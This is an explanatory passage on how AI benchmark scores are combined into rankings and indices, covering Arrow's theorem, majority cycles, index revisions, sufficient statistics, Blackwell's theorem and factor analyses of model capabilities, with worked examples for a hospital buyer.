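The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule based only on ranks has a serious fault. He was writing about voters and candidates, but the proof also works with measures in place of voters and AI systems in place of candidates. If there are at least two measures and three systems, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

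- It accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a complete and transitive ranking.
- If one system is better than another on every measure, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on their order on each measure, not on where any third system stands.
- No single measure always decides the order.

Each rule described so far gives up at least one of these conditions. A Borda count breaks the third, which is why D could affect the contest between B and C. Pairwise majority can break the first by producing a cycle, as it did for the divided committee. Ranking by danger-flagging and using accuracy only to break ties meets the first three, but danger-flagging then decides every comparison in which it isn't tied.

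The theorem doesn't show that all indices are arbitrary, because Arrow's conditions don't let a rule use the size of a difference. Under them, a lead of 22 points counts the same as a lead of one. A buyer with comparable scales and agreed trade-off rates can take those sizes into account. The hospital's sum in dollars always gives a transitive ranking, respects dominance, lets no single measure dictate the result and compares B with C without considering D. Strictly, it does break the third condition, because C could overtake B by becoming much cheaper even if the order on every measure stayed the same, but the hospital would want the ranking to change in that case.

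Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, had proposed voting rules as a replacement for average scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, then applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks ranked by mean win rate. In their example, three models take nine tests. Four tests rank them 1, 2, 3, three tests rank them 2, 3, 1, and the other two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. A fourth model then arrives, and the first three keep their order on every test. Model 1 beats the newcomer six times and model 2 beats it nine times, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives 17 for model 1, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

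To test how much lower-ranked models can change the order at the top of a ranking based on win rates, researchers took eleven published rankings, kept the top fifth of each, and added back whichever lower-ranked models disturbed the order most. In more than half of the rankings, some model moved at least half the length of the shortlist. But seven of the eleven rankings covered only 26 systems each, so their shortlists had about five models, and half that length is only two places.

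Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to average scores, as Zhang and Hardt acknowledge, so they calculated how average scores would change if a share of the correct answers in a test were replaced with random ones. This preserves the order of the models on that test but shrinks the gaps between them. Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests, replacing the right share of answers on each test could move some model about 45 places, even with at least half of the answers on every test left intact.

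They call this change irrelevant, which is true only if order is all that matters. In an average, shrinking the gaps between scores on a test is the same as reducing that test's weight, which matters to a buyer who has agreed on weights. But most leaderboards have no agreed weights, and for them the result shows how much the ranking depends on accidents such as the number of mislabelled answers.

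Rankings were less stable when the tests ranked the models more differently. Across the average-score benchmarks, the correlation between this disagreement and instability was 0.96. Some link is expected, because if every test gives the same order, each model scores higher on every test than the models below it, and changing the weights can't change the ranking. Weights have more influence when the tests measure different things, and benchmarks usually include several tests for that purpose.

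### When majorities give a consistent order

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ask when pairwise majority works after all. They used HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and compared models on accuracy and efficiency. In formal logic, three models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
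| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each win is on two of the three measures, but the wins form a cycle, so no ranking of the models can match all of them.

The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But they searched many combinations of models and measures for cycles, so this doesn't mean that most comparisons fail. In a more systematic test, pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The formal logic cycle also depends on very small differences. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 0.08 seconds and a sixth of a byte, and a majority vote lets these outweigh 25 percentage points of accuracy. Any buyer who put a price on seconds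 and bytes would get a consistent order.

Averaging ranks avoids cycles, but it makes the order of two models depend on which other models are in the list. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two models already in the list. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on speed but not GPT-3.5's.

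Cycles can't occur if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of measures is odd. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that each measure has one best point on the line and results get steadily worse on either side of it. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948. If the best model for each measure is marked on the line, with one mark per measure, the model at the middle mark beats every other model by a majority. It ranks higher than any model to its left on every measure whose mark is in the middle or further right, and those measures are a majority. The same reasoning applies to models on its right. Once the middle model is removed, the argument can be repeated for the models that are left.

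With three models, the condition means that one of them never comes last. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 never came last, and it beat each of the other two models on two of the three measures. In the formal logic example, each model comes last once, so the condition fails.

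The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Much of this agreement arose because four of the six measures were slightly different ways of checking whether an answer was correct. This held for 411 of the 415 combinations that used only those measures, but for only 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or length. Rankings were also less often single-peaked when they included more models. With three measures, 93% of the rankings of three models were single-peaked, but only 23% of the rankings of nine models were. We therefore can't assume that rankings will be single-peaked on a long leaderboard that combines quality with time or length.

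The majority order can be consistent even when the condition fails. A, B and C each come last on one of the hospital's measures, so the rankings are not single-peaked, yet the majority order is C, B, A. It is consistent because C is either first or last on every measure, which meets another of the paper's conditions, group separability.

If no such condition holds, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking directly whether the majority order is consistent. If it isn't, they suggest looking for one model that beats all the others or, failing that, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, comparing seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy and two kinds of running time. Only four datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 gave a consistent order, another 21 had one method that beat all the others, and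 18 of the remaining 19 gave a group smaller than the full seven.

Majority voting can produce a consistent order that differs from the buyer's. The hospital's majority winner is C, but its trade-off rates favour B. The paper allows for unequal importance by counting a measure more than once, and B wins if danger-flagging counts three times. But danger-flagging then gets three votes whether the lead is 17 points or a tenth of a point, so a buyer who knows their trade-off rates has little reason to use this method.

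### When the index itself changes

An index's scale can also change when its makers replace the tests. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 61.2 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, and a few days later Artificial Analysis gave it 53 on version 4.3. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had switched to a newer version of Terminal-Bench and added a test of office automation, not because Astra had become worse.

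Other models fell by different amounts. Claude Fable 5 had 60 points in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1, and 50 on version 4.3. Claude Opus 5 had 63 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 51 in September. An old score therefore can't be converted into a new one by subtracting a fixed number of points. If OpenAI's table used the August version, Opus 5 was ahead of Astra on that version and behind it on the next, in September.

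Revisions to the index also reversed the order of Fable 5.1 and Astra. Fable 5.1 led by 4.5 points in OpenAI's table, but Astra led by eight points on the index's next major version, so a buyer who trusted the index would have chosen a different model depending on when they checked it.

Publishers have good reasons to revise an index. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored as high as 73 before version 4.0, which brought them down to 50 or below to leave room for improvement. Artificial Analysis also rescores many older models on the new version, so buyers can compare them with the latest ones on the same scale. Revisions cause problems when someone treats a score as a fixed standard. If the hospital had written a tender in August that required at least 55 points, Opus 5 would have qualified easily, but by 7 September no model would have met the requirement.

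## Checking that the score keeps the information the decision needs

Two systems can have the same score but very different profiles. At the hospital's prices, C scores 425, and so would a new system E with 85% accuracy, 95% danger-flagging and a cost of $20. Someone who knows only the score can't tell them apart. Statisticians and decision theorists have worked out when this doesn't matter.

### When a total loses nothing

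A statistic is any number computed from data. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) gives the textbook definition of a sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient for an unknown quantity if, once the statistic's value is known, the probability of each possible data set doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ, and ten flips give seven heads. Each sequence with seven heads has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, so all 120 are equally likely whatever θ is. The order of the flips therefore gives no further information about θ, and the number of heads is sufficient.

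This assumes that θ stays the same throughout. Someone who suspects the coin was swapped after the fifth flip needs to know the order of the results.

Test scores can be sufficient in the same way. In the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)). The number of correct answers is then sufficient for ability. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* explains that a tester can therefore ignore which questions the person got right.

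Under the model, if two people take the same test and get the same number of questions right, the one who answered harder questions does not get a higher ability estimate. Suppose a test has one easy question (δ = 0) and one hard one (δ = 2), and someone gets exactly one right. The probability of getting only the easy one right is e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of getting only the hard one right. Ability cancels out of this ratio, so it is the same for a beginner and an expert. A person who got only the hard question right also missed the easy one, and the extra evidence of low ability from that miss exactly offsets the extra evidence of high ability from the hard question.

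The psychometrician Gerhard Fischer showed that the converse also holds. He assumed that the total score is sufficient, added a few other assumptions, such as that a single ability lies behind all the answers, and derived the Rasch model. Under those other assumptions, a tester who treats the total score as containing all the information the answers give about ability is implicitly assuming the Rasch model.

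*The Parental Stress Scale revisited* lists five requirements. The questions must measure one thing, and people with more of it must tend to score higher. For people of equal ability, the answer to one question must not help predict the answer to another, and background characteristics must not affect the answers. The order of difficulty must also be the same for everyone. AI tests can easily violate these requirements. If ten questions concern one long document, a model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong. If one developer's training data included some of the answers, those questions will be easier for its models than for other equally able models.

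Questions can also differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers. The formula then becomes e^(a(θ−δ)) / (1 + e^(a(θ−δ))), where a is the question's discrimination. The sufficient statistic is now a weighted total, in which each correct answer counts for a, rather than the plain total. According to *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order* (2018), the ability estimate always rises with this weighted total. A correct answer to one question with a discrimination of 2 therefore counts as much as correct answers to two questions with a discrimination of 1.

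On multiple-choice tests, even a score with fixed question weights loses information, because people can guess. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) gives a formula in which the best weight for a question depends on the ability of the person answering. With four options and a 25% chance of guessing correctly, a question keeps 96% of its full weight for someone with a 90% chance of getting it right. It keeps only half for someone with a 40% chance, because a correct answer may well have been a lucky guess.

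*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) shows the difference between plain and weighted averages in data on language models. Models with similar estimated ability could have different plain averages, so a graph of ability against the plain average split into two branches. When the researchers weighted each answer by the question's discrimination, the branches nearly merged into one curve. They warn that this doesn't show that the differences between model families have disappeared, because the equation they used to estimate ability forces the weighted average to follow estimated ability closely.

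A pass-or-fail decision may also need more information than a total provides. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) compares two models that classify people as proficient or not. One classifies everyone with a total of four or more as proficient. The other allows the questions to differ more, so people with totals of two, three, four or five can be classified either way, depending on which questions they got right.

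### General ability and particular skills

The weights that make a total sufficient for ability depend on how sharply the questions separate test-takers, not on which skills a buyer cares about. This wouldn't matter if a single ability determined every result, because the total would then also contain all the information about each skill. But most systems have particular strengths and weaknesses, so the total can leave out information the buyer needs.

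Suppose a system's result on each of two tests, writing and spotting dangers, is its general ability plus a strength specific to that test. The specific strengths are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The average of the two results then contains all the information they give about general ability. A system with 80 for writing and 60 for spotting dangers has the same average as one with 60 and 80, so we should give both the same estimate of general ability. A hospital that needs a system to spot dangers should still choose the second.

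Factor analyses of benchmarks try to measure how much of the variation in real AI test results comes from general ability. Even if most of it does, the remaining variation may be what separates the two systems on a buyer's shortlist.

### Blackwell's theorem

In 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell published a theorem that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by adding noise. A source here means anything, such as a trial or a benchmark, that gives a report, with known probabilities for each report in each possible state of the world.

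Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a system is safe. Trial X gives the right answer 90% of the time, and trial Y gives it 80% of the time. Anyone with X's report can imitate Y by reversing the report at random one time in eight, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. Someone with X's report can therefore do at least as well as someone with Y's, whatever the decision, because they could add this noise and then act as someone with Y's would.

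The converse is harder to prove. If no way of adding noise to X produces Y, then Y is better than X for some decision, with some stakes and prior beliefs. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) proves both directions and calls the result the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem.

Many sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose one trial fails every unsafe system and half of the safe ones. A pass proves that a system is safe, so a buyer who insists on certainty before buying needs this trial. Suppose another trial passes every safe system and half of the unsafe ones. A fail proves that a system is unsafe, so a regulator who needs certainty before banning a product needs this one. Adding noise can't create proof, so neither trial can reproduce the other's results. Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, remark that in practice most sources are incomparable under a closely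 related ordering.

By Blackwell's theorem, an index is never more informative than the profile behind it, because anyone with the profile can compute the index. An index can make a pattern in the separate results easier to see, but it can't add one that isn't there. Making patterns easier to see is still a real advantage, because the theorem assumes that the decision-maker can use all the information perfectly and without effort, which a busy buyer can't.

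The theorem also gives another way to understand sufficiency. A score is sufficient if someone who knows only the score could randomly generate a profile as useful as the real one. In the two-question Rasch test, someone told that a person got one answer right can choose the easy question as the one answered correctly with 88% probability, and the hard one otherwise. They can do this without knowing the person's ability, and the invented answers are as informative about that ability as the real ones.

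A nearly sufficient score also comes with a guarantee, which van Rooyen credits to Lucien Le Cam. Suppose the invented profiles are so close to the real ones that the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point, and the losses from a decision range from $0 to $1,000. Using the score instead of the profile then raises the average loss by at most $10. This holds for every decision with losses in that range, so a publisher could in principle promise it to buyers it has never met.

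### Sufficient for one decision

Few indices keep nearly all the information in a profile of measures, but a buyer with one decision to make only needs the score to keep the information relevant to that decision.

Suppose the hospital has bought either C or E for a ward with many high-risk patients, and the ward knows only that its system scores 425. The two systems tie at the hospital's usual prices, but missed dangers matter more in this ward. The ward has to decide whether a doctor should check every summary. The benefits of each choice, after allowing for the doctor's time, are:

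| Choice | With E | With C | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor checks | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| No check | 100 | 0 | 50 |

If both systems are equally likely, the ward's best choice is to check, with an expected benefit of 60. A ward that sees the profile will skip the check if it has E and keep it if it has C. It gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80. Seeing the profile therefore adds 20 to the expected benefit, which is the most the ward should give up to find out which system it has.

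Now suppose that skipping the check with C yields 70 instead of 0. The ward should then skip the check with either system, and its expected benefit is 85 whether or not it sees the profile. The profile therefore has no value for this decision, although C and E are as different as before.

In general, if S is the score, x the profile and u(a, x) the benefit of action a with profile x, the value of seeing the profile is

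E[max over a of u(a, x)] − E[max over a of E(u(a, x) | S)].

The first term is the average result when the decision-maker picks the best action for each profile, and the second is the average result when they must pick one action for all profiles with the same score. The difference is never negative. It is zero exactly when, for every score that can occur, some action is best for all the profiles that can occur with that score.

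The profile's value also depends on how uncertain the ward is. In the original example, if the probability of E is 95%, the ward will skip the check and average 95. With the profile it would average 98, so the profile is worth only 3. The profile is worth most, 24, when the probability of E is 60%, because the ward is then indifferent between checking and skipping the check.

### A score given to a controller

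*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) applies this test inside an AI system. It studies a controller, a program that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for more information or refuse. The controller receives only a few features taken from the model's internal activity. Li and Shen call these features decision-sufficient if the best possible controller using them does as well, on average, as the best one with full information about the situation.

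In one pair of cases, the controller received the same two on/off signals for a harmless request about a meeting and a referral and for a request to fabricate documents. Human raters scored the responses, and the researchers converted the ratings into losses from 0 to 1:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

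A controller that could tell the requests apart would help with the first and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. One that can't must treat them alike, and its best choice is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The missing information therefore adds 0.2625 to the average loss. Li and Shen chose this pair after seeing the data, to illustrate the problem, so the typical increase is smaller. Over all the cases the raters scored, the increase ranged from 0.0345 to 0.1166, depending on the set of cases and on how the researchers extracted the features.

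A controller may do badly because it lacks information it needs, because its designers allowed it only simple rules, or because they trained it poorly. Decisions based on a single score can fail in the same three ways. The score may not contain what the buyer needs, the buyer may be bound by a crude rule such as "always take the highest score", or the buyer may have set a threshold badly. A better rule can fix the last two problems, but the first requires more information.

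Li and Shen also show that comparing cases two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose three cases look identical to the controller. Asking and helping are both perfect in the first, asking and refusing in the second, and refusing and helping in the third. Any two cases share a perfect response, but no response is perfect for all three. Comparing pairs is enough when there are only two possible actions, such as checking or not checking, but with three actions the ward would have to compare systems with the same score in groups of three.

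A buyer who estimates the value of a profile from a small trial will probably overestimate it, because the action that looks best for each profile will look best partly by luck. Li and Shen warn about the same bias in their own calculations.

### Different decisions, different rankings

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, consider a company that has to choose one forecasting model for many customers without knowing what they will use it for. The better-calibrated model may be the less useful one. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that, for example, it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another forecaster might correctly say 0% or 100% on nearly every day but occasionally say 49% when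 the true chance is 51%, which makes it slightly miscalibrated but far more useful.

Feng and colleagues propose a measure called the informativeness gap, which is the largest advantage that one forecaster has over another in any decision, with payoffs scaled so that the outcome can change the payoff of any action by at most 1. For calibrated forecasters A and B, A's gap over B is zero exactly when B is at least as good as A in Blackwell's sense, meaning at least as good for every decision. If each forecaster is better for some decisions, both gaps are positive, and a single ranking can't replace the two numbers.

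*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether seeing an AI's predictions made novices' judgments more useful. The study asked 300 novices to judge the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, before and after they saw the predictions. A common measure of usefulness is resolution, the variance of the probabilities after correcting them for miscalibration.

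They describe two imaginary systems, which we can call P and Q. Half of the cells are cancerous, and both systems are perfectly calibrated. P gives a sixth of the cells a 0% probability of cancer, two thirds a 50% probability and the remaining sixth a 100% probability. Q gives half of the cells a probability of about 21% and the other half about 79%. Both systems have a resolution of 1/12, so they tie on that measure.

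Now suppose a doctor acts whenever the probability exceeds a threshold, which is low if missing a cancer is much worse than acting needlessly. In the units of the study, the systems are worth:

| Threshold for acting | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.292 | 0.269 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.144 |

With a threshold of 25%, P is better because it rules out cancer with certainty in a sixth of the cases, while Q's low reports of 21% are too close to the threshold to help much. With a threshold of 50%, Q is better because P's many reports of 50% are no use. P's largest advantage over Q is about 0.07 by Feng and colleagues' formula, and Q's largest advantage over P is about 0.12.

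The researchers conclude that when neither system is better at every threshold, "there is no context-free ranking". They recommend plotting each system's value at every threshold instead of forcing all systems onto one scale. The novices' own judgments were easier to compare because their corrected judgments were slightly more informative at every threshold after they had seen the AI's predictions. There was no obvious difference between the three ways of displaying those predictions.

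However, a publisher whose readers had thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100% could reasonably rank systems by resolution. If we average each system's value over all those thresholds, giving each the same weight, P and Q come out exactly equal. A doctor has one threshold for a given decision and would do better to look at the value there.

The same problem arises with security permissions for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looks at pairs of permission sets that are each just enough for a task, where neither set contains the other. Single-number risk scales gave equal scores to the two sets in over 90% of such pairs for Google's services. But when the researchers scored 150 pairs on four separate measures of risk, two of the measures ranked the sets in opposite orders in 43 pairs. An administrator who saw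 only a tied score would not know they had to choose between two kinds of risk.

### What economists mean by sufficient statistics

Economists use the same phrase in another sense, which Raj Chetty made popular with his 2009 survey *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis*. Chetty argues that a few measured responses are often enough to tell whether a small change in policy makes people better off, without modeling everyone's preferences, incomes and options.

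Suppose the government taxes a product at $2 a unit and considers adding 10 cents. Buyers who keep buying pay more, but the government receives the extra money, so these sales create no overall loss. Buyers who stop were almost indifferent at the old price, so they lose very little. The main loss is the $2 of tax that the government no longer collects on each lost sale. If sales fall by 50 units, the loss is about $100. To estimate this loss, an economist needs to know the tax and how sales respond to it, but not why anyone buys the product.

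This works because the change is small. If the tax rose from $2 to $6, some people who stopped buying would have valued the product at nearly $6 more than it cost to make, so a lost sale could cost society much more than $2. Sales might also respond differently at higher prices. The economist would have to measure how sales respond across that whole range or go back to modelling preferences.

In statistics, a sufficient statistic keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. Chetty's statistics are closer to being sufficient for a single decision, because they may be enough to judge one small change even if they leave out most information about buyers.

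### Why weighted sums work best for similar options

Weights have the same strength and the same limitation. If a value function v is smooth, its value near a profile x is approximately

v(x + h) ≈ v(x) + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where h is the difference between the two profiles and each weight w is the slope of v at x, or how much v rises per extra point on that measure. A buyer with a complicated value function can therefore rank similar systems by a weighted sum. The error typically grows with the square of the difference, so a difference ten times as large gives an error about a hundred times as large.

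Suppose the hospital's rate of $2 for a point of danger-flagging is right for systems like A, which misses 10% of high-risk cases, but the hospital minds each further missed danger more than the last. Its true value function might be

3 × accuracy − 0.1 × (percentage of dangers missed)² − cost.

If a system matched A but flagged 91% of dangers, the weighted sum would put it $2 ahead of A, and the true function would put it $1.90 ahead. The 10 cents hardly matters. If it flagged only 80%, the weighted sum would put it $20 behind and the true function $30 behind. For the actual systems, the leads over A are:

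| System | Lead over A by the weighted sum | Lead over A by the true function |
|---|---|---|
| B | $12 | $7.10 |
| C | $9 | −$1 |
| E | $9 | $6.50 |

The weighted sum picks the right winner, but it ranks C above A, although A is slightly better. It also gives C and E the same score, even though E is better by $7.50. C and E differ by 10 points on accuracy and 15 on danger-flagging, so equal scores don't show that two options are similar enough for the weights to be reliable. The buyer needs the profile to check the differences on each measure.

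The approximation fails even for very similar systems if the value function has a jump, as it does under a hard limit.

The hospital can check whether one set of weights is adequate by estimating how much a point of danger-flagging is worth to it at each end of the range. If its true value function is the one above, its estimates will be about $4 when a system flags 80% of dangers and about 60 cents when it flags 97%. Because these estimates are so far apart, the hospital should use a curved term for danger-flagging instead of a fixed weight. If both estimates were close to $2, it could keep the weighted sum.

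## How much of AI test results one number captures

If a single ability determined how well a model did on every test, a buyer could predict the model's whole profile from one score, apart from chance variation. Test results fit this description fairly closely across several years of models, but much less closely across the few models a buyer is likely to choose between.

### Correlations, components and factors

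Researchers start with a correlation matrix, a table of how closely the results on each pair of tests go together. A correlation of 1 means that results on one test rise in a straight line with results on the other, and 0 means that there is no such pattern. Suppose many models take four tests:

| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Maths 1 | Maths 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
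| Coding 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Maths 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Maths 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each of the four tests is first scaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. The best weights here are 0.5 on each test, which give a sum with a variance of 3.3, or 82.5% of the total. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is coding minus maths and accounts for 12.5%. Differences between the two coding tests and between the two maths tests make up the other 5%.

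A plain average therefore summarises this table well, but it isn't the best predictor of any one test. The average of the other three tests explains 70% of the variation in Coding 1, while the best weighting of the same three, which relies mostly on Coding 2, explains 82%.

Factor analysis splits each result into a part due to factors shared with other tests and a part specific to the test, including chance variation. A test's loading on a factor shows how strongly the test depends on it. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Researchers often report a factor's share of the common variance, which leaves out the test-specific part, so these percentages aren't comparable with shares of the total variance.

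Most of the studies below use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions are real. Even in a table of random numbers, some components explain more variance than others, so the researcher generates random tables the same size as the real one and keeps only the components that explain more variance than their random counterparts. With few models, the random components are large, so a small but real dimension can easily fail the test.

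### How Epoch fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict the score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the S-shaped formula for exam questions that differ in discrimination, applied to the percentage score on a whole benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.22 and GPT-4 1.60. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, they should score 79%, 61% and 31%.

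A computer picks all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Because the sets of tests overlap across models, the method can compare two models with no test in common.

The formula depends only on α(C − D), so its output stays the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The zero and unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

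Ho and colleagues' model assumes that a single number can cleanly capture a system's capabilities, which they write "is of course not the case". They used one number because it was the simplest version of the idea and they wanted to see whether it would be informative.

### Evidence for one main dimension

The fitted formula explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Capability also predicted METR's time horizons, which weren't part of the fit. It explained 85% of the variation in their logarithm, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

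Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. So a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in coding too. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 also means that nearly a quarter of model pairs rank in the opposite order on the second test.

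The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, though some agreement is guaranteed because they are among its inputs. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index is a much weaker guide for a buyer who cares about the skill behind that benchmark.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one factor in a larger analysis, using Artificial Analysis results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The factor, the only one kept by parallel analysis, accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The researchers conclude that many benchmarks measure the same underlying thing and that testers should look for abilities these benchmarks miss.

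One study tried three tests adapted from neuropsychology on ten models. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. But one part, completing a pattern of shapes in an image, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. This hints at an ability that the general factor leaves out, but the evidence is weak because, with only ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68.

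### "Claudiness" and other leftovers

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for about half of the variance in scores and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second-largest seems to reflect what one company chose to work on. It gives positive weights to agentic tests, in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long task, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

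GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini are both among the five lowest-scoring models on the second component. That component is uncorrelated with general ability and instead separates models by their mix of strengths. A buyer choosing between two models with the same index score would want to know how their strengths differ.

The evidence for Claudiness is thin, however. The component only just reached the level that random data would produce, and many of the scores behind it were estimated from the five most similar models. Ho and colleagues found a compatible pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, a visual test, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The two analyses aren't independent, though, because both draw on Epoch's collection of scores.

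Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall, but less well on other tests. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field.

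The problem with giving each test-taker a single ability score is more obvious when people take the tests too. Most people solve the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI tests almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can put people above models on one test and below them on the other. An unofficial version of the index from late summer 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It puts the best models above every group of people on scientific knowledge, but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

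Those four axes depend partly on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs gave different axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones.

### Size, scale and the number of factors

A general factor could also reflect something simpler, such as model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 kinds of reasoning task across 4,395 models. Kearns then used each model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, to predict its scores, and correlated the parts of the scores that size didn't predict. The average fell to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains unexplained.

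Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%.

That drop came from a change in the scale of the scores, not from including size. Kearns had used a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. With this transformation but no adjustment for size, the largest factor also accounted for 41%.

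The preferred model predicted hidden tasks with an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant. The thesis therefore gives stronger evidence that the number of factors depends on the scoring scale than that general ability is just size. The effect of changing the scale also varies. When *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) applied a similar transformation to other data, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Lewis's objection that test scores don't have equal intervals therefore applies to factor analysis as well as to averages.

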